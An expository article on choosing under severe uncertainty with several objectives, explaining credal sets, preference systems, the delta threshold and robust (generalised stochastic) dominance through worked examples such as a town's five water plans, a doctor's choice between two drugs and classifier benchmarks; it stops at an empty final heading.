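# Choosing under severe uncertainty with several competing objectives

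## What is uncertain when options are judged on several objectives?

Expected utility maximisation, the standard method in decision theory, requires a probability for each way the unknown facts may turn out and a number for how good each possible result would be. The chooser averages those numbers for each option, weighted by probability, and takes the option with the highest average. In many decisions people have neither the probabilities nor the numbers. A town planning its water supply may have no reliable probabilities for future rainfall, and its residents may disagree about how to weigh a healthy river against a full reservoir. The theory of choosing under severe uncertainty with several competing objectives covers such cases. "Severe" here means that the evidence does not single out one probability distribution. Theorists work with every probability distribution and every way of valuing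 results that the available information allows, and they study which conclusions hold across all of them.

### States, options and scores

A *state* is one way the unknown facts may turn out. An *option* is something the chooser can pick, and it leads to exactly one *consequence* in each state. In *Contributions to the Decision Theoretic Foundations of Machine Learning and Robust Statistics*, Jansen (2025) defines an option, which he calls an "act", as a function from states to consequences, and a decision problem as a set of such functions. Under this definition, the only uncertainty about the facts is which state will occur.

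Suppose that a town must pick one of five water plans and that only two rainfall patterns are possible, state 1 and state 2. The town judges the consequences in two respects, water supply and river health. Each such respect is an *objective*; some papers say "target". A *score* is a consequence's rating on one objective, from 0 to 1, with higher being better. The five plans have these scores:

| Plan | Supply, state 1 | River health, state 1 | Supply, state 2 | River health, state 2 |
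|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.51 |

Plans 1 and 2 depend on opposite rainfall patterns to do well. Plan 3 is mediocre whatever happens, and plan 4 protects the river but supplies less water. Plan 5 is similar to plan 1, but it supplies a little less water and leaves the river very slightly healthier.

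The scale of such numbers determines how they can be used. *Ordinal* scores only rank consequences, so 0.9 is better than 0.5, but the size of the gap means nothing. *Cardinal* scores also let one compare differences, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 is a bigger improvement than a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. *Concepts for decision making under severe uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2017) shows why this matters with a medical example. A patient has one of two diseases, and the doctor does not know which. The first drug kills the patient if it is disease 1 and cures the patient if it is disease 2. The second drug relieves the symptoms by 30% or 20%, depending on the disease. A second patient faces the same choice, except that the first drug brings 10% relief instead of death if it is disease 1.

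If the doctor knows only how the four consequences rank, the two cases are identical. In both, the first drug leads to either the worst consequence or the best, and the second drug leads to one of the two in the middle. A cautious doctor who looks only at each drug's worst result would give both patients the second drug. That seems reasonable for the first patient but odd for the second, because the doctor would be passing up a possible cure to avoid the small drop from 30% relief to 10%. The only reason to treat the patients differently is the size of the gaps between consequences, which ordinal scores leave out.

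The town's scores are cardinal on both objectives, but real problems often mix cardinal and ordinal scores. In *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022) compare algorithms on running time and performance, which they treat as cardinal, and on explainability, for which they have only ordered labels.

### Doubt about the facts

The town needs to know how likely each state is. If p is the probability of state 1, then state 2 has probability 1 − p. In the classical theory the town would have a single value of p, but here its hydrologists will commit only to a range between 0.3 and 0.7.

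Decision theorists call the set of all probability distributions that the evidence allows a *credal set*. The set has one member if the evidence fixes every probability, and it contains every distribution if there is no evidence. Jansen points out that all intermediate degrees of knowledge fit between these two cases. Evidence can take forms other than a range for one probability. Experts may be able to rank the states by likelihood without giving numbers, or they may know bounds on an average, such as mean annual rainfall. Jansen and colleagues define a credal set by a finite list of such bounds. The set contains every distribution under which certain quantities have expected values within stated limits. (The *expected value* of a quantity is its average over the states, with each state weighted by its probability.) When the number of states is finite, such a set has finitely many corner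 points, which makes computation much easier. The town's credal set has two corner points, p = 0.3 and p = 0.7.

A credal set contains probability distributions without indicating which are more plausible, unlike a probability distribution over probabilities. This makes it awkward to use. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) explains that an option may have more than one expected utility when there are several distributions, so the chooser cannot simply maximise expected utility.

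The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives two reasons someone might decline to state an exact probability, as the hydrologists might if pressed for a best guess. The statistician I. J. Good held that most personal probabilities belong only to some interval of values, and readers have usually taken him to mean that people have exact probabilities but poor access to them. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that a person could see their own state of mind clearly and still decline to name a number, out of a "very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence did not warrant one. Levi's reason is stronger because better questioning might eventually uncover a number that people have but can't easily access, whereas on his view there may be no number to uncover until more evidence arrives.

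Levi also required credal sets to be convex, meaning that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. He regarded the averages as possible ways to resolve the conflict between the two, which a person who has suspended judgement should not rule out. But averaging can remove independence that both distributions share. Suppose two engineers agree that two pumps fail independently of each other, but one puts the chance of each failure at 0.1 and the other at 0.5. In the equal-weight average of their distributions, each pump fails with probability 0.3 and both fail with probability 0.13, whereas independence would make the probability of both failing 0.09. This problem does not arise for the town, because a range for a single number p is already convex.

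### Doubt about the values

Even perfect knowledge of the rainfall would leave the town with a second problem, because plan 4 is better for the river and plan 3 is better for supply in both states. To rank them the town needs a *value model*, a function that turns a consequence's scores into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum,

w × supply + (1 − w) × river health,

where w is the weight on supply. The weight works as an exchange rate. At w = 0.7, a gain of 0.1 in supply makes up for a loss of about 0.23 in river health. At w = 0.3 the same gain makes up for a loss of only about 0.04. A weighted sum also presupposes cardinal scores, since trading one gain against another requires their sizes.

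The town council cannot agree on w and will say only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Such doubt can come from incomplete data or from incomplete preferences. *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) describes an example of each. In the first, a company has too few survey answers to reconstruct everything its customers prefer, though the preferences themselves may be complete. In the second, a person knows some possible outcomes well from experience and others hardly at all. This person can rank the familiar outcomes, and perhaps say by how much they differ, but cannot compare the rest. Further surveys would not help in the second case, because the person has no settled preference for a survey to find. Jansen and colleagues model both cases with the set of all value models that agree with the available judgements.

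An *admissible pair* is one distribution from the credal set together with one value model from the allowed set. For the town it is simply a pair of numbers (p, w), each between 0.3 and 0.7. Any one pair is enough to evaluate a plan. Let a₁ and b₁ be the plan's supply and river scores in state 1, and a₂ and b₂ its scores in state 2. Its expected weighted score is

V(p, w) = p × [w·a₁ + (1 − w)·b₁] + (1 − p) × [w·a₂ + (1 − w)·b₂].

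When p and w are both 0.7, plan 1 has a weighted score of 0.78 in state 1 and 0.36 in state 2, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.654. Plan 4's is 0.41. If w falls to 0.3 and the forecast p stays at 0.7, plan 1 drops to 0.566 and plan 4 rises to 0.69, which makes plan 4 the better plan.

The two doubts affect other pairs of plans differently. Plan 1's score minus plan 2's is 0.6w(2p − 1). For any positive w, plan 1 is ahead when p is above one half and behind when p is below it, so the weights don't affect which of the two is better. The forecast doesn't affect the choice between plans 3 and 4. Plan 3 always gets 0.5 and plan 4 gets 0.9 − 0.7w, so plan 4 is ahead until w passes 4/7, or about 0.57. Better climate science would therefore help the town choose between plans 1 and 2, but not between plans 3 and 4. The choice between plans 1 and 4 can depend on both the forecast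 and the weights. At w = 0.5, for example, plan 1 is ahead only if p is greater than one half.

### The Pareto front

With a single p and a single w, the town could rank all five plans from best to worst, but with ranges for both, it may be able to rank only some pairs. Mathematicians call a transitive ranking that can leave some pairs unranked a *partial order*. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. A ranking that also lets different options tie is strictly a *preorder*, but the distinction will rarely matter here.

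The oldest way to obtain a partial order from several objectives is Pareto comparison, which uses no weights or probabilities. One option beats another if it scores at least as high on every objective in every state, and higher on at least one objective in at least one state. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other option beats.

None of the five water plans is Pareto-dominated, so the Pareto comparison does not narrow the town's choice. Plan 1 has the highest supply score in state 1 and plan 2 has the highest in state 2, so no other plan can dominate either of them. Plan 4 is undominated because it has the best river score in both states. Plan 3 is the only plan that scores at least 0.5 on supply in both states. Only plan 4 matches plan 5's river score of 0.51, but plan 4 supplies far less water in state 1.

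Plan 5's place on the front is questionable. It scores 0.1 lower than plan 1 on supply in each state and only 0.01 higher on river health. A Pareto comparison uses only the direction of a difference, so an advantage of 0.01 is enough to keep a plan on the front. The more objectives and states there are, the more likely an option is to be slightly ahead on at least one objective in some state.

Jansen and colleagues' comparison of algorithms has the same problem on a larger scale. They invented data for six algorithms, each scored on three objectives in five scenarios. All six are on the Pareto front, yet the sixth algorithm does worse than the first on fourteen of its fifteen scores. It stays on the front because it has the best running time in the fifth scenario, which they assume is no more likely than any other. A Pareto comparison cannot use that assumption, just as it cannot use the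 town's ranges for p and w.

An option is *undominated* if no available option strictly beats it. It *dominates all* if it is at least as good as every available option. In a complete ranking, the same options meet both definitions, but in a partial order an option can be undominated only because it cannot be compared with the others. Under Pareto comparison, all five plans are undominated and none dominates all, so although nothing beats plan 5, it is not at least as good as every other plan. With finitely many options, at least one is always undominated, but there may be none that dominates all. Jansen and colleagues therefore treat the options that dominate all as optimal, and the undominated ones as those there is no reason to reject, given the information. They call an option that dominates all "maximal", whereas the statistician Peter Walley used "maximality" for a rule that keeps the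 undominated options.

### Where the ideas come from

The framework of states, acts and consequences goes back to Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage showed that a person whose preferences are complete and meet certain other conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, with one probability distribution and one utility function. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* became the classic work on consequences with several dimensions and the trade-offs between those dimensions.

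Objections to using a single probability distribution are older than Savage's book. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi defended the use of sets of probabilities from 1974 onwards, and Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the field its most complete theory and did much to popularise the name "imprecise probabilities". In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi also denied that a rational person must have a single ranking of their values, and argued that people often have to choose before they have balanced one value against another.

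Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin combined the work on sets of probabilities with the work on several objectives, first in general terms in 2017 and 2018 and then for explicitly multi-objective problems in 2022. Levi had already relaxed both of Savage's inputs at once by allowing sets of utilities alongside sets of probabilities. Jansen and colleagues credit Mats Danielson and Love Ekenberg, who in 1998 compared options across all pairs of probabilities and utilities that fit a set of imprecise statements. They also cite a 2017 method by Matthias Troffaes and Ullrika Sahlin for problems much like the town's, in which the chooser states exactly how good each level of each objective is but gives only rough weights for combining them. Jansen and colleagues added a way to use cardinal information that covers only some comparisons. Their set of value models comes from a *preference system*, a record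 of which consequences rank above which and, where anyone can tell, which improvements are larger than which.

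## How can doubt about the value model be written down?

The town council's range for w, from 0.3 to 0.7, is the simplest way to write down doubt about values, since it leaves open only the weights in a weighted sum. With more than two objectives, each has its own weight, the weights add up to 1, and the chooser limits them with statements such as "cost matters at most half as much as river health". Troffaes and Sahlin (2017), in *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences*, attribute the popularity of weighted sums to their simplicity, since each objective has only one unknown number. They also admit that the formula's assumptions are restrictive and easy to criticise.

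One of those assumptions is that a gain on one objective is worth the same whatever happens on the others. Suppose some residents think a healthy river means little to a town short of drinking water. They might value a consequence by multiplying its two scores. A rise in river health from 0.4 to 0.5 would then add 0.09 when supply is 0.9 but only 0.03 when supply is 0.3, a result that no choice of w gives.

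To include these residents, the town can use a set of value models that are not all weighted sums. (Most of the literature calls a value model a *utility function*.) One consequence is at least as good as another if every model in the set gives it at least as high a value. The two are unranked if some models give the first a higher value and others give the second a higher value. A range of weights is the special case in which every model is a weighted sum. It is hard to specify which functions belong in the set. Nobody can list infinitely many of them, and a list with one function per council member would work only if each member had already settled on one.

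### Preference systems

Jansen and colleagues derive the set from judgements that people can make. Formally, a preference system consists of a set of consequences and two relations:

- The first relation records which consequences are at least as good as which others.
- The second relation records which improvements are at least as large as which others. An improvement here is an exchange of one consequence for another that is at least as good.

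Both relations must be transitive, but either may leave some pairs unranked. The second may be empty, which makes the information purely ordinal.

A single entry in the second relation can settle a choice. In the earlier example, the patient's first drug brings either 10% relief or a cure, depending on the disease, while the second brings 30% or 20% relief respectively. The doctor need only judge that going from 20% relief to a cure is a larger improvement than going from 10% to 30%, without saying how much larger. If the disease that the first drug cures is at least as likely as the other, the first drug then has the higher expected value under every value model that fits the doctor's judgements.

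A preference system is *consistent* if at least one function u, with values between 0 and 1, fits both relations. This means that

- if a is at least as good as b, then u(a) ≥ u(b), with equality only when a and b are equally good;
- if exchanging b for a is at least as large an improvement as exchanging d for c, then u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), with equality only when the two improvements are equally large.

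People's judgements can easily be inconsistent. Someone might strictly prefer c to a, yet hold that a improves on b by at least as much as c does. No value function fits both judgements. When there are finitely many consequences, linear programming can check consistency. The program treats the value of each consequence as an unknown, requires every strict judgement to hold by a margin of at least ε, and maximises ε. The judgements are consistent if the largest possible ε is above zero.

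The set of value models contains every function that fits. If a function fits, halving all its values gives another that fits and carries the same information, so Jansen and colleagues fix the scale by assigning 0 to the worst consequence and 1 to the best.

Preference systems are more general than weight ranges because they don't assume a formula, but they can't produce every possible set of value models. If two functions fit a person's judgements, any average of them also fits, so no preference system yields a set that contains only the favourite models of two council members.

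### Objectives on different scales

If a problem has scores on several objectives, the analyst can build a preference system from the scores alone. Jansen and colleagues give a construction that works when some objectives are cardinal and others only ordinal. One consequence is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on every objective. To compare two improvements, from y to x and from y′ to x′, they set two conditions for the first to count as at least as large:

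- on every cardinal objective, x − y ≥ x′ − y′;
- on every ordinal objective, x ≥ x′ ≥ y′ ≥ y.

Ordinal scores don't show the size of a step, so the ordinal condition requires one step to contain the other. For example, going from "poor" to "excellent" can't be a smaller step than going from "fair" to "good", because it includes that step.

An earlier example by Jansen and colleagues follows the same pattern. A woman compares job offers on monthly salary, which is cardinal, and on benefits, where all she can say is that a package is better if it includes everything in another package and more. Take two improvements:

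- from a salary of 1,000 with an overtime premium to 1,700 with an overtime premium and child care;
- from 2,000 with an overtime premium to 2,500 with the same premium.

The first improvement adds 700 and child care, while the second adds 500 and leaves the benefits unchanged. The first must therefore be the larger improvement under every value model in the set. If the second had also added flexible hours, neither change in benefits would contain the other, and the two improvements would be unranked.

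The same example shows that the construction makes a strong assumption. It treats a salary increase from 1,700 to 2,300 plus advanced training as exactly as large an improvement as an increase from 2,400 to 3,000 plus advanced training, because the other benefits are the same throughout. Many people would value an extra 600 more at the lower salary, and no value model in the set can represent their preferences.

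### When the value model has to be a weighted sum

This assumption has a drastic effect if all the objectives are cardinal and the set of consequences includes every possible combination of scores. Let the list of scores x = (x₁, …, xᵣ) represent a consequence, and let u be any value model that fits.

1. If two improvements raise every score by the same amounts, each is at least as large as the other. They must therefore have equal value, wherever they start.
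2. The worst consequence has value 0, so a gain of d from there is worth u(d). A further gain of e is worth u(e), because the starting point doesn't matter. Hence u(d + e) = u(d) + u(e).
3. Let wⱼ be the value of a score of 1 on objective j and 0 on all the others. Ten gains of 0.1 on that objective are equally valuable and add up to wⱼ, so each is worth wⱼ/10. The same argument works for every fraction. Since u always rises with the score, the values between fractions must follow the same line, and a score of xⱼ is worth wⱼxⱼ.
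4. Adding up the objectives gives u(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wᵣxᵣ. The weights are positive because a higher score is always strictly better, and they sum to 1 because the best consequence has value 1.

Every weighted sum with positive weights also fits, so the set consists of exactly these sums. *Decision Making under Weakly Structured Information* (Jansen, 2024) contains a related theorem. Under a single probability distribution, one option can be at least as good as another for all the fitting value models only if its expected score is at least as high on each cardinal objective.

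The general framework thus gives a weighted sum with unknown weights again, and the town's w could be anything between 0 and 1. The council would have to add two judgements to recover the narrower range. The first is that full supply with the worst river health is at least as good as no supply with river health of 3/7. This implies w ≥ (3/7)(1 − w), so w is at least 0.3. The second is the same judgement with the objectives swapped, which implies that w is at most 0.7.

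In this setting, the scores must already reflect any diminishing returns. An analyst who turns running times into scores by dividing by the longest time assumes that every second saved is worth the same. Troffaes and Sahlin describe a standard remedy. For each level of an objective, the analyst asks the chooser to compare having that level for certain with a gamble that gives the best level with probability α and the worst level otherwise. The α at which the chooser finds the two equally good becomes the score. A half-full reservoir could then score 0.8. But this method rescales one objective at a time, so it can't capture the preferences of the residents who care about the river only when there is enough to drink.

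### Fewer consequences, fewer restrictions

Jansen and colleagues apply their construction only to the consequences that the available options can produce and to the all-zero and all-one score lists. This restriction matters because the derivation relied on being able to divide a gain into equal steps and start it anywhere. The town's five plans have six distinct consequences between them, and the two score lists bring the total to eight. The table gives three value models that fit the construction without the council's limits on w.

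| Supply, river health | Plain average | Diminishing returns | Equal eighths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.375 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.51 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.375 |
| 0.8, 0.51 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With river health at 0.5, the second model gives a value of 0.13 to a rise in supply from 0.3 to 0.5 and only 0.17 to a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, although the second rise is twice as large. A weighted sum would give the second rise exactly twice the value of the first. Some values are still the same in every fitting model. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 always get a value of 0.5, because they lie halfway between the worst consequence and the best.

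This extra freedom depends on which options are available. Suppose someone proposes a sixth plan that leads to supply of 0.7 and river health of 0.5. The rise in supply from 0.5 to 0.9 now divides into two steps of 0.2, each of which must be worth as much as the rise from 0.3 to 0.5. That rules out the second model, although the council's values haven't changed. An analyst who wants to allow for diminishing returns should say so explicitly instead of relying on gaps in the list of consequences.

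### What could justify a positive delta?

Even a small preference system usually allows some odd value models. For example, if a person strictly prefers a to b, a model that values a only a billionth higher than b still fits. To exclude such models, Jansen and colleagues set a minimum difference, *delta* (δ), on the value scale from 0 to 1. They keep only the models in which every strictly preferred option is valued at least δ higher than the alternative, and every strictly larger improvement exceeds the smaller one by at least δ.

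Delta has an upper limit because all the strict differences have to fit between 0 and 1. That limit is the largest ε that the linear program finds. In the job example, which has twelve consequences, Jansen and colleagues calculate a maximum of 0.037. If the system includes every possible combination of scores, no positive delta works.

For the town, the maximum is 0.125. Going from the worst consequence to scores of 0.5 and 0.5 is worth exactly 0.5. The available consequences also include improvements in the two scores of 0.3 and 0.5, of 0.1 and 0.5, and of 0 and 0.39, each worth strictly less than the one before. Including the last step down to no improvement, there are four strict differences that add up to 0.5, so they cannot all be greater than 0.125.

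At that maximum, only the value model in the last column of the table is left. It makes plans 3 and 4 equally good, and plans 1 and 5 equally good. All doubt about values has disappeared, even though the council has made no further judgements. The remaining model isn't a weighted sum, because every weighted sum drops out once delta reaches 0.02. The available consequences include two improvements that differ only by 0.02 in river health, and a weighted sum values that difference at 0.02(1 − w), which is always less than 0.02.

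A positive delta needs justification because it excludes value models that the stated preferences allow. Jansen and colleagues offer two justifications. Delta could be the smallest difference in value that the person can notice, like the just noticeable difference between two weights or two sounds in psychophysics. Or it could prevent differences too small to matter from influencing the decision. Jansen describes delta in the second way, as a means of excluding value models that are "too extreme".

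The first justification is plausible when a person has stated the strict preferences directly, since someone who says that a is better than b has presumably noticed a difference. It is not plausible when an analyst infers the preferences from a table of scores, because a gap of 0.01 in river health then counts as a strict preference even if nobody would notice it, and delta requires that gap to matter. Plan 5 ties with plan 1 this way, since its lead of 0.01 on the river makes up for its deficit of 0.1 on supply, an effect that a safeguard against trivial differences should not have.

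Measuring delta is also hard. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments to measure it are less straightforward when preferences are incomplete, and they leave their design to future work. When they compared six algorithms, they set delta to zero, half the maximum and the maximum, with larger values ruling out more algorithms. But the maximum depends on the list of consequences and doesn't measure what anyone can notice.

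They do suggest a better procedure for rules that compare the options' lowest or highest expected values. The analyst raises delta from near zero until the rule first separates two options, then asks the chooser whether it is acceptable to ignore differences in value below that level. The analyst ranks the options only if the chooser agrees, so delta becomes a judgement that the chooser has endorsed. Without that endorsement, conclusions that hold only for a positive delta should carry little weight.

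### Getting the judgements from people

The usual way to find weights is *swing weighting*. The chooser imagines every objective at its worst level, then imagines swinging one objective at a time to its best level. The chooser rates how much each swing would improve the outcome, and the analyst divides each rating by the sum of the ratings to get the weights.

Troffaes and Sahlin found no account in the literature of what these ratings mean in terms of choices, so they gave one. They take the most valuable swing as the reference. For each other objective, they look for the probability α that makes the chooser indifferent between getting that objective's swing for certain and getting the reference swing with that probability. If α is 0.5, the objective has half the weight of the reference objective.

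A chooser who can't give an exact α can give a lower and an upper limit. The chooser prefers the certain swing below the lower limit, prefers the gamble above the upper limit, and states no preference in between. *Decision support by interval SMART/SWING* (Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Salo, 2005) had already let people give intervals when asked about the ratios of weights. Troffaes and Sahlin's version ties the intervals to choices between gambles.

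The standard questions wouldn't work for the town, because they require the council to identify the most valuable swing, and it can't say whether supply or the river matters more. Troffaes and Sahlin allow other reference points for this case. The council could compare a certain outcome, with full supply and the worst river health, to a gamble that gives the best of both with probability α and the worst of both otherwise. If supply has weight w, the certain outcome is worth w and the gamble is worth α. The council would refuse the gamble when α is below 0.3, accept it when α is above 0.7, and have no answer in between.

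Troffaes and Sahlin illustrate their method with six ways of dealing with an invasive crayfish, each scored from 1 to 4 on five objectives. They start from a situation that is best on every objective and consider one-step drops, because people find small changes easier to compare than extremes. In one illustrative judgement, a one-step drop for the duration of the damage is better than an 80% chance of a one-step drop for harm to living things, but worse than a 70% chance of it. The weight on duration is then between 0.7 and 0.8 times the weight on harm. With four such judgements, the weight on harm is between 0.36 and 0.43 and the weight on cost is between 0.04 and 0.08.

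These narrow ranges depend on treating the scores from 1 to 4 as exact measures of value. If the crayfish survive, the score for harm falls to 1, but the chooser has judged only a drop from 4 to 3. If the third step down is much worse than the first, the weights will understate the damage. Troffaes and Sahlin acknowledge that allowing for doubt about these scores as well would make the calculations much harder.

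Preference systems require more questions. The first relation is relatively easy to learn, because people reveal it when they choose. For the second, Jansen and colleagues suggest asking people to imagine that they own two objects, a and b, and to say whether they would rather exchange a for c or b for d. Twelve consequences form 66 pairs, and comparing each pair with every other would take 2,145 questions, which is too many to ask in practice.

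*Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2022) proposes two methods that aim to recover both relations from as few simple ranking questions as possible. In the first, people only rank consequences, and the analyst infers the strength of their preferences from how long they take to answer. In the second, people also label how strong each preference is, which gives an approximate version of the second relation. Answering times are easy to collect, but someone may be slow because a description is long or unfamiliar, even when the preference is strong. Labels avoid this problem but are less precise, since "strong" may cover preferences of quite different strengths.

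For both methods, *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* gives conditions under which the answers yield the person's true preference system. It also shows that an analyst can sometimes find an optimal option before the system is complete. The town's first two plans, for example, lead to the same two consequences in opposite states, so once the council agrees that more water is better, further questions about its values won't help it choose between them.

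## When does one option beat another under every admissible model?

Two options can rank in opposite orders under different admissible pairs of a probability distribution and a value model, as plans 1 and 4 did. A cautious chooser can count one option as better only when no admissible pair reverses the order.

Let M be the credal set and U the set of allowed value models. Option X *robustly dominates* option Y if

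E_π[u(X)] ≥ E_π[u(Y)] for every distribution π in M and every value model u in U.

Here E_π[u(X)] is the average value of X's consequences over the states, weighted by π. X *strictly* dominates Y if X robustly dominates Y but not the reverse, which means X is at least as good under every admissible pair and better under at least one. Jansen and colleagues define the relation this way for problems with several objectives. Their set U depends on delta, the smallest difference in value that a strict preference must make. Raising delta can only shrink U, so unranked options may become ranked. An option that dominates another still does, though the two may become tied.

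Robust dominance is transitive because each admissible pair ranks the options by number. Weaker comparisons often aren't transitive. Jansen and colleagues (2018) list six relations that differ in whether X must be at least as good as Y under every distribution or only some, and under every value model or only some. In general, only the relation that requires X to be at least as good under every distribution and every value model is guaranteed to be transitive. The town's plans show how transitivity can fail when a comparison needs to hold under only some distributions. Plan 5 is better than plan 2 if p is 0.7, and plan 2 is better than plan 1 if p is 0.3, yet plan 5 is worse than plan 1 under every admissible pair.

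### The town's five plans

Plan 1 supplies 0.1 more than plan 5 in both states and scores 0.01 lower on river health. Its lead in expected weighted score is therefore

0.1w − 0.01(1 − w) = 0.11w − 0.01.

The forecast p drops out because the differences are the same in both states. The lead is positive whenever w is above 1/11, or about 0.09. Since the council puts w at 0.3 or more, the lead is at least 0.023, and plan 1 strictly dominates plan 5. This result depends on the council's limits, since a resident who gave supply a weight of only 0.05 would prefer plan 5.

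For the other comparisons, the town needs to check only four admissible pairs of p and w. The difference between two plans is linear in p when w is fixed, and linear in w when p is fixed, so its lowest and highest values occur where p and w are both at an end of their ranges. The table gives plan 1's lead over each other plan at those four points.

| Plan 1's lead over | p = 0.3, w = 0.3 | p = 0.3, w = 0.7 | p = 0.7, w = 0.3 | p = 0.7, w = 0.7 |
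|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 2 | −0.072 | −0.168 | 0.072 | 0.168 |
| Plan 3 | −0.006 | −0.014 | 0.066 | 0.154 |
| Plan 4 | −0.196 | 0.076 | −0.124 | 0.244 |
| Plan 5 | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.067 |

Two plans are unranked if their row contains both signs. The remaining comparisons, among plans 2 to 5, all have both signs too. Plans 1 to 4 are therefore undominated, and no plan dominates all the others.

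Plan 1 comes close to dominating plan 3. It falls behind only if p is below one third, and then by at most 0.014. If the hydrologists could raise the lower end of their range from 0.3 to one third, plan 3 would be eliminated. But one option dominates another only if it does at least as well under every pair, so a single pair under which it does worse, however slightly, leaves the two unranked.

Danielson and Ekenberg's earlier rule can be stricter still. As Jansen and colleagues describe it, X must lead by at least a threshold t under every pair, and robust dominance is the case where t is zero. If t were 0.05, even plans 1 and 5 would be unranked.

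### From Pareto comparison to expected utility

Several older ways of comparing options are special cases of robust dominance. They differ in how much the chooser knows.

| Probabilities | Value models | Robust dominance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution | One | Ranking by expected utility |
| One distribution | All that fit a ranking of consequences | First-order stochastic dominance |
| A credal set | One | Bewley's dominance |
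| Every possible distribution | All that fit a ranking of consequences | Pareto comparison |

The table applies when delta is zero. If only the value model is known, X beats Y when X has higher expected utility than Y under every distribution in the credal set. This criterion is associated with the economist Truman Bewley.

*First-order stochastic dominance* applies when the chooser knows the probabilities but can only rank the consequences. If all the consequences lie on one scale, X dominates Y when X is at least as likely as Y to reach any given level. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to preference systems, which is why robust dominance is also called *generalised stochastic dominance*.

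First-order dominance can rank options that Pareto comparison cannot. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, invented results for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Two of them have these accuracies and training speeds on four data sets:

| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
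|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| B | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Each classifier is more accurate on two data sets, so both are on the Pareto front. Suppose the four data sets are equally likely. B's results in reverse order are the same as A's, except that B has 0.99 where A has 0.96. Anyone who prefers higher accuracy at the same speed should therefore choose B, however they trade accuracy against speed. Pareto comparison does not show that B is better because it compares results only within the same data set.

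Knowing more about the chooser's values allows more options to be ranked. *Second-order stochastic dominance* is restricted to value models with diminishing returns, under which each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria* (2026) describes the step from first to second order as coarse and uses fractional orders in between. Preference systems can also fill this gap. Jansen and colleagues mention a chooser who knows that returns diminish for some consequences but doesn't know whether they do for the rest.

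### How to check for dominance

Nobody can test infinitely many value models and distributions one at a time. If the states and consequences are finite in number, a series of linear programs gives an exact answer. To test whether X robustly dominates Y, Jansen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Treat the value of each consequence as an unknown number, with 0 for the worst and 1 for the best.
2. Require these values to fit the preference system, using the same linear constraints as the consistency check but with delta as the margin for every strict judgement.
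3. Choose one corner point of the credal set. For each consequence, subtract the probability that Y leads to it from the probability that X does.
4. Multiply these differences by the unknown values and add them up. The sum is X's lead over Y.
5. Find the smallest lead that the constraints allow.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other corner points. X dominates Y if none of the smallest leads is negative.

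The corner points of the credal set have to be handled separately because the product of unknown probabilities and unknown values isn't linear, so it can't go in a linear program. Checking the corner points is enough because every distribution in the set is a weighted average of them. For any given value model, X's lead under such a distribution is the same weighted average of its leads at the corners, so it can't be negative if none of those leads is negative.

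In the earlier choice between two drugs, the first brings 10% relief for disease 1 and a cure for disease 2, while the second brings 30% relief for disease 1 and 20% for disease 2. If 10% relief has value 0, a cure has value 1, and 30% and 20% relief have values x and y, the ranking requires 1 ≥ x ≥ y ≥ 0. The doctor also judges that going from 20% relief to a cure is a larger improvement than going from 10% to 30% relief, which adds 1 − y ≥ x.

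Suppose that disease 1 is no more likely than disease 2. The credal set then has two corner points:

- If disease 2 is certain, the first drug leads by 1 − y. The constraints keep y at or below one half, so the smallest lead is 0.5.
- If the diseases are equally likely, the first drug leads by (1 − x − y)/2. The constraints keep x + y at or below 1, so the smallest lead is 0.

Neither number is negative, so the first drug dominates the second. The second doesn't dominate the first, because it does worse when disease 2 is certain. The cautious doctor who compared only the drugs' worst results was following Abraham Wald's maximin criterion, which uses neither the judgement about the improvements nor the probabilities.

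In the example, X's smallest lead of 0 requires x + y to equal exactly 1. That would make the two improvements equal, but the doctor judged one to be strictly larger. The program includes such borderline value models when delta is zero, but this doesn't affect the test. If a borderline model gives X a negative lead, the analyst can mix it with a small share of a model that fits all the strict judgements. The mixture also fits them, and X's lead stays negative if the share is small enough.

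### Six algorithms in five scenarios

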